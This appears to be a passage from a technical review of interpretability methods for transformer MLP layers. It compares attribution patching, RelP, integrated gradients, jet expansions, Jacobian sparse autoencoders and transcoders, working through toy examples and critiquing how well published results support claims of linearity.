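The first MLP layer is a likely cause of the poor correlation. In GPT-2 Small it works as an extension of the embedding, so swapping its output at the changed name replaces much of the information that later layers receive about that token. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found attribution patching particularly unreliable at this layer. The task relies mainly on attention heads, so few MLP outputs are likely to have large effects, and a bad estimate for one influential layer could make the correlation poor even if the other estimates were accurate.

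RelP's correlation of 0.992 means that its estimates are nearly proportional to the true effects. It doesn't show that they are the right size, because doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged. The test also covers only one task, with prompts built from three templates.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, an older method for explaining image classifiers, replaces the gradient at the starting point with the average gradient along the straight line from a to a′. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* used this average, which gives the exact change in a smooth function's output when computed with enough steps.

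With few steps, the estimate depends on where the points fall. In the toy layer, three of ten evenly spaced points between 3.5 and 5 fall below the boundary and seven fall above it, so the estimate is 12 instead of 11.5. A narrow boundary is much easier to miss. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 within 2% of the path and is flat elsewhere. Ten points spaced a tenth of the path apart will usually miss the rise and give an estimate of 0. If one point lands on the rise, where the slope is 50, the estimate is 5 instead of 1.

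Averaging gradients over ten steps also loses much of linearisation's speed advantage. For a single activation, it takes ten forward and backward passes, while patching takes one forward pass. Integrated gradients are useful mainly for dividing one change among the thousands of neurons or sparse features in a layer, since the same ten steps give attributions for all of them.

One gradient may be enough if we only want to know which inputs matter most. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) ranked the tokens in a prompt by how strongly small changes to them affect the final vector along a chosen direction. They deleted the top 5, 10 or 20% and measured how much less likely the correct next token became. In six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, their best gradient-based rankings matched or beat integrated gradients on LAMBADA and on German–English translation. Deleting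 a token is a large change, so the gradient was informative well beyond small changes, but the test only checks the order of the effects, not their sizes.

### AtP\*: repairs outside the MLP layer

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They used its estimates to choose promising components, then checked those components with real patching. An estimate that is too high does little harm because the check can correct it, but a component whose estimate is too low may never get checked. They found two common causes of these low estimates and fixed both in a method called AtP\*.

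The first error arises when an activation starts in a flat part of a nonlinear function and patching moves it out. The slope at the starting point is near zero, so the estimate is too, even if the patched value has a large effect. They found this often in attention, where the weight on a token hardly changes while its score is far above or below the others. To fix this, they recompute the attention weights with the patched value and use gradients only for the rest of the network.

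The second cause of error is cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total of 0.10. If the linearisation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass, setting the gradient through a different layer to zero each time, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. In one test on Pythia-12B, this recovered three neurons whose effects the basic method had badly underestimated.

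Neither repair changes the slope that the gradient uses for GELU. Even so, basic attribution patching beat every alternative the researchers tried for single neurons. But they measured how well the estimates ranked the neurons, not how close the estimates were to the true effects, and they doubted that the method would be as accurate for whole layers. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, by Syed, Rager and Conmy, also used gradients for ranking. Its version of attribution patching estimated the importance of connections between components, discarded the least important, and outperformed earlier automated methods.

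### RelP: a different slope for GELU

RelP changes the treatment of GELU itself. Instead of the slope at z, it uses the same frozen factor as Golden, Φ(z). Geometrically, this replaces the tangent with the line from the origin to the current point on the curve. The table compares the estimates for one neuron whose value before GELU changes between −1 and 2:

| Method | Slope used | From −1 to 2 | From 2 to −1 |
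|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, AtP\* | tangent at the starting point | −0.25 | −3.26 |
| RelP | Φ(z) at the starting point | 0.48 | −2.93 |
| Integrated gradients, many steps | average along the path | 2.11 | −2.11 |
| True change | | 2.11 | −2.11 |

The fixed factor avoids the wrong sign, since Φ(z) is never negative, but it still gives less than a quarter of the true rise in one direction and overshoots in the other. With ReLU, it would make no difference, because ReLU's slope and its ratio of output to input are both 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. In the toy layer, RelP therefore gives the same 2 and −22 as attribution patching.

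It would therefore be surprising if the new slope for GELU alone had raised the correlation from 0.006 to 0.956. In GPT-2 and Pythia, RelP makes one other change, which is to hold the divisor in the normalisation fixed. Suppose patching replaces a vector x with a vector x′ of the same length and at right angles to it. If we ignore the subtraction of the mean, the normalised vector changes by

(x′ − x)/‖x‖.

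Lengthening or shortening a vector x doesn't affect its normalised version, so the tangent of the normalisation at x leaves out any change along x. If x is replaced by a perpendicular vector x′ of the same length, the tangent therefore predicts a change of x′/‖x‖, which adds the new vector without removing the old one. Holding the divisor fixed at ‖x‖ gives the exact change, (x′ − x)/‖x‖.

Kramár and colleagues discuss a similar argument by Nanda, who recommended fixing the divisor when patching large components. Two activations from similar prompts often have similar lengths, even if they point in different directions. This may explain much of RelP's advantage for GPT-2's first MLP layer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied both changes together, so their correlations don't show how much each contributed. Making the changes one at a time would be an easy way to test this.

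They also compared RelP with ten-step integrated gradients on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, by finding small sets of components and checking how much of the model's performance each set preserved. RelP did about as well with a fraction of the computation, and better when the components were neurons. However, the weak result for Qwen2-7B means we can't assume the same accuracy in larger models. Qwen2-7B's gated layers also required an extra rule, which halves the gradient through the product of the two projections.

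### Exact at one input

Golden's detached Jacobian, the matrix left after freezing a network's nonlinear factors, is meant to reconstruct the output at one input, not to predict the effect of changing that input. Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³ with 64-bit numbers. An earlier version of the paper reported about 10⁻⁶ at 32 bits and 10⁻³ at 16 bits. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, as one would expect if rounding were its only source.

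Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input does not generally reproduce the output. For a GELU neuron with no bias and an input of 1, the slope times the input is 1.083, while the output is 0.841. The ordinary Jacobian is still the right linear map for predicting how small changes to the input affect the output.

In gated layers, the frozen version can get the change in output wrong by a factor of two, however small the change in input. Suppose the gate and the other projection both equal z, so the output is z². Freezing the gate at z = 3 gives the function 3z, which correctly equals 9 at that point. At z = 3.1, the frozen version gives 9.3, but the true value is 9.61 and the tangent gives 9.6.

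An exact reconstruction also doesn't identify what caused the output. Suppose a gate equals 2 because of one input, the other projection equals 3 because of another input, and the layer multiplies them to get 6. Freezing the gate attributes the whole 6 to the second input, while freezing the other projection attributes it to the first. Both reconstructions are exact, yet setting either input to zero would remove the entire output. Golden freezes the gate, which is a reasonable convention, but the reconstruction error is the same for either choice.

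Golden also interprets the matrices. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Each input token has its own matrix, and a few directions account for most of it. These directions correspond to words such as "most" and "one" on the output side, and "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side. This is a plausible interpretation of the prediction, but confirming that the model depends on those directions would require changing them and rerunning the original network.

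### Activation plateaus

The examples so far assume that real changes often cross a boundary. An informal study of GPT-2 Large, posted on an online forum, provides evidence that they do. The researchers took pairs of texts that were identical except for the last token and recorded the residual-stream vectors at that token early in the model. They then moved from one vector to the other in small steps, rotating the direction gradually and changing the length evenly so that the vector didn't become unusually short halfway. They put each intermediate vector back into the model and compared the resulting output with the outputs for the two original texts.

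For some pairs of texts, the output moved steadily from one text's result to the other's. For others, it hardly changed at first, switched quickly somewhere in the middle, and then hardly changed again. The researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus.

Attention could also produce plateaus, because attention weights barely respond when one score is far above or below the rest. The researchers tested this by fixing the outputs of either all the attention layers or all the MLP layers at their averages over the whole path. The plateaus remained almost unchanged when they fixed the attention outputs, but disappeared when they fixed the MLP outputs. Variation in the MLP outputs is therefore necessary for the plateaus and nearly sufficient to produce them.

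Normalisation does not seem to be essential, since the curves looked almost the same in the version of GPT-2 Large from which Baroni and colleagues had removed it. It may still contribute in the ordinary model, because the residual vectors became shorter near the boundary, and a given change to a vector affects its normalised value more when the vector is short.

The researchers also computed the Jacobian of each MLP layer along the path. Its Frobenius norm rose sharply at the boundary, as did the number of neurons whose outputs changed sign for a given change in the layer's input. Both results fit a piecewise-linear picture, in which the regime changes only when many neurons cross their boundaries together. They don't show that any one layer switches sharply, because the plateaus became flatter and the boundaries steeper gradually from layer to layer.

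A simple curve shows how gentle bends can add up. Let each of several layers turn a position t between 0 and 1 into 3t² − 2t³. This curve is flat at both ends, and its slope in the middle is only 1.5. After three layers, the slope in the middle is 1.5³, or about 3.4, and a quarter of the way along the path the output has covered only 1.2% of its total distance. (Real layers also add their input back, so their curves would bend less.)

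A plateau is the worst case for a gradient taken at a real token. At t = 0, the slope is zero, so attribution patching predicts no change, although going to t = 1 changes the output completely. In the middle, the three-layer slope predicts a further change of 1.7 when only 0.5 remains. Plateaus could help explain why most of the single-gradient predictions in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* were close to zero, but nobody has checked whether the two occur on the same prompts.

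The study illustrates its results mainly with one pair with plateaus and one without, and doesn't estimate how common plateaus are. The intermediate vectors are also artificial, because no token produced them. A path through vectors that real text produces might be smoother or cross different boundaries.

### Higher-order expansions

A first-order approximation leaves out curvature. Adding a second-order term gives

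f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ + ½·D²f(x)[δ, δ],

where D²f(x) contains the second derivatives. For a change δ = u + v, this adds the interaction D²f(x)[u, v], which is the part of the effect that appears only when both changes occur. An ordinary Jacobian can't represent it, since the effects of u and v always add. For one MLP layer, the interaction is

W_out·(σ″(z) ⊙ (W_in·u) ⊙ (W_in·v)),

where z = W_in·x + b_in, so it can be computed neuron by neuron. With GELU, σ″(z) = φ(z)(2 − z²), which is largest at z = 0 and almost zero in the two flat ranges.

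Higher-order terms help most for neurons on the bend of GELU. When z goes from −1 to −0.5, the output rises by 0.0044. The first-order estimate is −0.042, the second-order estimate is −0.011, and the third-order estimate is 0.0037. Over a longer step, from −1 to 2, adding terms doesn't steadily improve the estimate. Orders one to four give −0.25, 0.84, 4.11 and 5.74, while the true change is 2.11. For a neuron that starts deep in the flat range, an extra term can make the estimate worse. Going from −3 to 1 raises the output by 0.85, but the first-order estimate is −0.05 and the second-order estimate is −0.30.

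*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies such expansions to whole networks. A jet is the polynomial obtained by cutting off an expansion at a chosen order. The method expands each block around separate contributions to the residual stream and combines the results with weights that sum to 1. Repeating this block by block splits the model's output into paths from input to output, plus a remainder that contains everything the polynomials miss. The fullest version has 2^L paths for a network with L blocks. The simplest case is the logit lens, an expansion of order zero around a middle layer's vector.

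In the toy layer, let the input 5 again be the sum of contributions 3 and 2. The first-order expansion around 3 gives 5 + 2 = 7 at x = 5, and the one around 2 gives 4 + 3 = 7. Any weighted average of them is also 7, so the remainder is 10. Higher-order terms don't reduce it, because all higher derivatives at 2 and 3 are zero. The explicit remainder shows that the two contributions interact, but not how the exceptional neuron's output of 10 depends on each of them.

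With smooth activation functions, adding more terms doesn't necessarily make the remainder vanish either. Chen and colleagues explain that the separate contributions can lie far from their sum, and that raising the order of the expansion doesn't remove this error. They therefore present the expansions as exact rewritings of the network rather than approximations, though they report that the remainder can be small in practice.

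Leaving out the remainder can affect the conclusions. In *Jet Expansions*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) use selected paths to estimate which words tend to follow which in a model's output, without running the model on any text. By this measure, the weight of toxic word pairs fell only from 0.102 in Llama 2 7B to 0.093 in its chat version, while the score on a test of toxic output fell from 21.25 to zero. They take this as a sign that toxic knowledge is mostly hidden in the chat model. But the two models could also differ in longer paths or in the remainder, where a nonlinear MLP layer can have a large effect that the word pairs don't show.

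## Are the links between sparse features across an MLP layer linear?

Even an accurate Jacobian of an MLP layer is hard to interpret, because it connects hundreds of input dimensions to hundreds of output dimensions, and few of these have a clear meaning on their own. Researchers therefore often rewrite the layer's inputs and outputs as combinations of sparse features and ask how the input features determine the output features.

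A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector x from a few directions out of a large dictionary:

s = φ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x ≈ W_dec·s + b_dec.

Each entry of s is the activation of one feature. The dictionary often has 30 to 60 times as many features as x has dimensions, but for any given x nearly all the activations are zero. Many features have a readable meaning, such as the word "old". A transcoder uses the same formula but learns to predict MLP(x) instead of x, so it is a wider substitute for the layer, with only a few neurons active at a time.

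### Why a link can be linear when the layer isn't

A layer's output can be linear in sparse features even when it is nonlinear in the layer's input, because the features' own thresholds can account for the nonlinearity. For example, the toy layer's output is nonlinear in x, but it is exactly s₁ + 10·s₂ for the features s₁ = ReLU(x + 2) and s₂ = ReLU(x − 4).

A link can also look linear because a single feature moves each neuron only a little. Suppose one input feature, with direction d, changes by t while the others stay the same. An output feature that reads the direction e then receives

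Σ_n (e·w_out,n)·σ(z_n + t·(w_in,n·d)) + constant,

where z_n is the value of neuron n before the change, and w_in,n and w_out,n are its input and output weights. If t shifts each z_n only slightly, every term is nearly straight. The bends that remain partly cancel, because some neurons push the output feature up and others push it down.

A straight link of this second kind is weak evidence that the layer as a whole is linear. In the toy layer, when one contribution to the input varies from 0 to 3, the link is straight whether the other contributions add up to 0 or 5, but its slope is 1 in the first case and 11 in the second. Even a layer that multiplied two features would have perfectly straight links, since s₁·s₂ is linear in s₁ for any fixed s₂.

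### Linear links in Pythia-70M

An early informal study, posted on an online forum in 2023, used sparse autoencoders on both sides of the MLP layers in Pythia-70M. The researchers trained a linear map and a small MLP to predict the output features from the input features, and compared the two errors for each output feature. In layer 1, the linear map's error was at most 0.001 higher than the small MLP's for 78% of features. The share was 96% in layer 2 and 97 to 99% in layers 3 to 5.

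Some of the fitted links were easy to interpret. One output feature in layer 1 was roughly 0.26 times a feature for "former", plus 0.23 times one for "old", plus 0.10 times one for "young". Another was 0.68 times a feature for "said" minus 0.21 times a feature for "said" after a quotation, so it picked out "said" where no quotation came before it.

A few features were extremely nonlinear. In layer 5, the largest gap between the two errors was 1.56 and the second largest was 0.012. In layers 1 to 4, ten of the twenty worst features (the worst five from each layer) were active on the first tokens of a text and on its first full stop or line break, where massive activations tend to occur.

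The high percentages are weaker evidence of linearity than they seem. The researchers called their threshold somewhat arbitrary, and they scaled the errors by layer, not by feature. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on one token in 10,000 and is otherwise zero. A map that always predicted zero would have a mean squared error of only 0.0001, so the feature would count as linear however the layer computes it. The fit is also correlational. An input feature and an output feature for "old" will rise and fall together whether or not the MLP layer uses one to produce the other.

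### Tracing features through a linearised layer

A two-week project from 2024, also posted on a forum, tested causes more directly. It traced five features in GELU-1L and GELU-2L, transformers with one and two blocks. The researchers linearised the MLP layer at a token where the output feature was strongly active and computed

J(x)ᵀ·e,

the input direction that increases the feature fastest. They compared this direction with the embedding of every token and with the outputs of the attention heads, to predict what else would activate the feature.

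Some of the linearisation's surprising predictions were right. One feature seemed to respond only to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, as in Python code. The linearisation predicted that the feature would also respond to a particular Hindi character. When the researchers ran the model on that character, the feature did respond, though more weakly.

Other predictions failed. For a feature that fires on the "'t" of "doesn't", the linearisation attributed only 0.34 of the activation in one example to attention, but replacing the attention output with that from another prompt changed the activation by 1.12. For a feature that fires on "it is" after punctuation, the full stop ranked only 9,097th among the tokens predicted to raise the activation through the relevant attention head, yet adding a full stop raised it.

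The linearisation was most accurate where the feature was already active. Adding the "'t" direction to the MLP layer's input raised the feature by 6.1 at the token "dont" but by only 2.9 at "testing", where the feature had been off. A linear layer would have given the same increase at both.

In GELU-2L, the researchers computed the direction J(x)ᵀ·e for one feature at 48 tokens and sorted the tokens by the feature's score. The average cosine between directions was 0.70 within the higher-scoring half, 0.31 within the lower half and 0.11 between the halves. The similarity rose abruptly at about the point where the feature began to fire. This is some of the more direct evidence for regimes, because each direction is the layer's Jacobian projected onto one feature. But tokens that activate the same feature probably have similar inputs, which would give them similar Jacobians even if the layer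 changed smoothly. Normalisation may also contribute to the differences between directions. In GELU-1L, the cosine between the directions at "testing" and "doesn't" was 0.77 when the normalisation's divisor was fixed and 0.32 when it was not.

Another difficulty was that no small group of inputs stood out. When the researchers expressed the GELU-2L feature in terms of the 16,384 features of the previous MLP layer, 512 had scores more than two standard deviations from the mean, roughly as many as a normal distribution would produce. They suggested training the autoencoders together to encourage sparser links.

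### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, studied these links in single MLP layers of Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained one autoencoder on the layer's input and one on its output, with a penalty on the absolute slopes of the links between their features. Each autoencoder keeps only its 32 strongest features at a token, which leaves 32 × 32 = 1,024 slopes to compute instead of about a billion. With a moderate penalty, far fewer slopes were large, and the features scored about as well on readability as those from ordinary autoencoders. In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, one of the strongest links joins two features that both fire just before "'t", on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn".

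A small slope at one point doesn't guarantee that a large change will have a small effect. To test large changes, the researchers varied one active input feature from 0 to at least 5 (the median activation was 2.5) and held the others fixed. Of 10,000 links, 88% were linear and 10% followed a JumpReLU, a function that is zero up to a threshold and then jumps to a straight line. The other 2% were neither.

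The jumps can't come from the MLP layer, because GELU is smooth. They come from the output autoencoder, which sets a feature to zero when it is no longer among the 32 strongest. Only the last 2% clearly reflect bends in the MLP layer.

In a second test, Farnik and colleagues lowered an input feature by 1. For 97.7% of 10 million links in layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the output feature changed by almost exactly the amount the slope predicted. This percentage counts every link equally, and the penalty makes most links tiny. A correct prediction is weak evidence of linearity when the slope is close to zero and the output hardly moves. The share of linear links was also higher than with ordinary autoencoders, so the penalty creates some of the linearity.

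Both tests change one feature at a time, so they can't show whether the slope is the same in other contexts. The researchers' summary statistics give some idea. In a linear layer, the slope between two given features would be the same at every token where both are active. The table gives the median over all pairs of features for the first two columns of numbers:

| Layer | Average size of the slope | Standard deviation across tokens | Tokens per pair: median | Tokens per pair: mean |
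|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0022 | 3 | 179 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0011 | 2 | 63 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 15 | 0.00068 | 0.00026 | 6 | 119 |

The slope of a typical link therefore varies between tokens by about 25% of its size in the two smaller models and 38% in the largest. These ratios are rough and probably too low, since a spread calculated from two or three tokens tends to be an underestimate. So most links are nearly linear in any one context, but the slope at one token only approximates the slope at another.

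The links were also sparser in trained models than in the same models with random weights. That comparison counts slopes above fixed thresholds, so the rescaling objection applies to it. The researchers checked that their penalty makes the Jacobian sparser and not just smaller, but only by comparing two kinds of autoencoder on a trained model. The comparison between trained and random models also measures only sparsity, so it doesn't show whether training makes the links more linear.

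The published method handles one ungated MLP layer at a time. A later approach, *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, removes weak links from the computation instead of only shrinking them, so there is no need to choose a threshold for which links count.

### Moving the nonlinearity into the features

Transcoders avoid linearising the original layer. A transcoder feature j with activation a_j adds a_j·d_j to the residual stream, where d_j is its output direction. If a feature i in a later layer reads the direction e_i, then, leaving normalisation aside, it receives

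a_j·(d_j·e_i).

The weight d_j·e_i is fixed, and only a_j depends on the text. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe this as a split between input-invariant and input-dependent terms. They trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

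The links are now linear by construction, and the only nonlinearity is in whether each feature is active and how strongly. In the toy layer, when the input 5 is the sum of 3 and 2, the feature s₂ receives 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. The contributions add exactly, but neither would have activated the feature alone. If the second contribution falls from 2 to 0.5, s₂ switches off and contributes nothing to the output.

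An attribution graph applies this idea to a single prompt. It holds the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for that prompt, so every remaining path between active features is linear. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports such a graph for GPT-2 Small, built with cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder feature reads the input of one MLP layer and helps predict the outputs of that layer and all later MLP layers.

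The transcoders are an imperfect substitute for the MLPs. Goodfire's best set had 49,152 features per layer and a token accuracy of 59%, which presumably means that GPT-2 with all its MLP outputs replaced made the same top prediction as the original on 59% of tokens. To make the graph match the real model, one measures the transcoders' errors on the prompt and adds them back as extra nodes. This guarantees the correct output, as Golden's frozen matrices do, so a correct output isn't evidence that the links are right. The error nodes also have no explanation in terms of earlier features.

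A transcoder can match an MLP layer's outputs closely and still get its slopes wrong, because it is trained to match the outputs and not the Jacobian. For example, a staircase with steps 0.1 high can stay within 0.05 of a straight line everywhere, although its slope is zero except at the jumps.

### Does a graph hold for other inputs?

Goodfire built its graph on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 should complete with a number above 11, then measured what the selected features did for about 100 other starting years. One important feature contributed only when the starting year ended in 11, and another only when it ended in 06 to 14. A third promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 after 1790. A graph for 1711 therefore poorly describes how the model handles 1790, even though the prompts differ by only two digits.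 Goodfire suggests that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

Rewording a sentence can change the features too. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase, measuring overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. For GPT-2's transcoders, the average overlap was 0.79 when they replaced one word with a synonym. It was 0.54 when a language model rephrased the sentence, so about 14 of the 20 features stayed in the top 20. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, the overlap after rephrasing was 0.13, or about 5 of 20. Some of the change is legitimate, because replacing one word also changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

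Ladner and Althoff also bounded the largest difference between each transcoder and its MLP layer for inputs near a given sentence. The difference grew in later layers, which they interpret as a loss of faithfulness. But part of the increase may come only from larger outputs, as with Balogh's fit residuals.

### Can the weights be read without the context?

If the links are fixed weights, one might be able to read them directly, without running the model on any text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) tested this under favourable conditions, using a model with one block, 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. With a transcoder in place of the MLP layer, the direct links between tokens, features and next-token scores are exactly linear and the same in every context. Written out in full, these links and the weights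 that determine attention total about 331 million.

Many large weights were misleading. When the model has read "ACETYLCHOLIN" and should add "E", the largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The researchers call such weights interference. The model has to fit many more connections than its 256-dimensional residual stream can keep separate, so some connections appear as side effects of others.

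They scored each weight for effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is the estimated size of the weight's effect on the model's predictions, and helpfulness is the rise in loss when they remove it. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down and put "E" second. The ranking worked less well for a feature that responds mainly to the ends of French words. It moved misleading links to Arabic script down, but left the most harmful weights mixed in with helpful ones among the more effective weights. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest raw weights were already helpful and easy to interpret.

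Even a helpful weight can be hard to interpret on its own. For example, one feature fires on line breaks in code, but its direct weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive. Attention supplies most of the feature's input on both line breaks and other whitespace, and strong negative weights suppress the feature on the other whitespace tokens.

Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But roughly half the sampled weights had a positive average helpfulness, which would leave tens of millions to interpret in a one-block model. The Transformer Circuits Thread study concludes that the model is still dense when expressed in these features, and that finding a better set of features is the most promising next step.

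Interference is a separate problem from nonlinearity. A link can be exactly linear and still have a weight that never matters, because its source and target rarely occur in the same context or because other paths outweigh it. According to the study, attribution graphs were originally built one prompt at a time to avoid interference.

### Do linear links fail on rare patterns?

If an MLP layer has an ordinary regime and some exceptions, links should bend mainly near the boundary between them. In the toy layer, a contribution of 2 has a bent link at x = 5, because removing it moves x from 5 to 3, across the boundary at 4. Its link is straight when x is well above or below the boundary. Features that are active only on rare combinations of tokens might therefore have many more bent links than common features.

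None of these studies tested this directly, and their headline percentages can't settle it. The 2023 study measured absolute error, which makes rarely active features look linear even if they aren't. Its most nonlinear features often responded to first tokens and delimiters, which occur in almost every text. The only hint in favour is that most of the least linear features in the last layer responded to unusual tokens.

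Farnik and colleagues sampled links from the features active at each token, so pairs that are often active together dominate the sample. In their Pythia-70M layer, the average pair of features was active together on 179 tokens and the median pair on 3. Nearly all links between rare features could be nonlinear without lowering the 88% figure much. The pruning results have a similar weakness, because an average rise in loss of 0.01 could include large rises on a few tokens.

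A direct test would group features by how often they fire, from perhaps one token in 100 to one in 100,000, and sample the same number of links from each group. For each link, one would remove the input feature completely, compare the effect with the Jacobian's prediction, and express the error as a fraction of the true change. Measuring the output feature before the autoencoder selects the strongest 32 would prevent artificial jumps. First tokens and others with massive activations would need their own group, and the groups should contain links of similar strength, since weak links are easy to predict in absolute terms. Farnik and colleagues have published their code, so much of the work would be the sampling.
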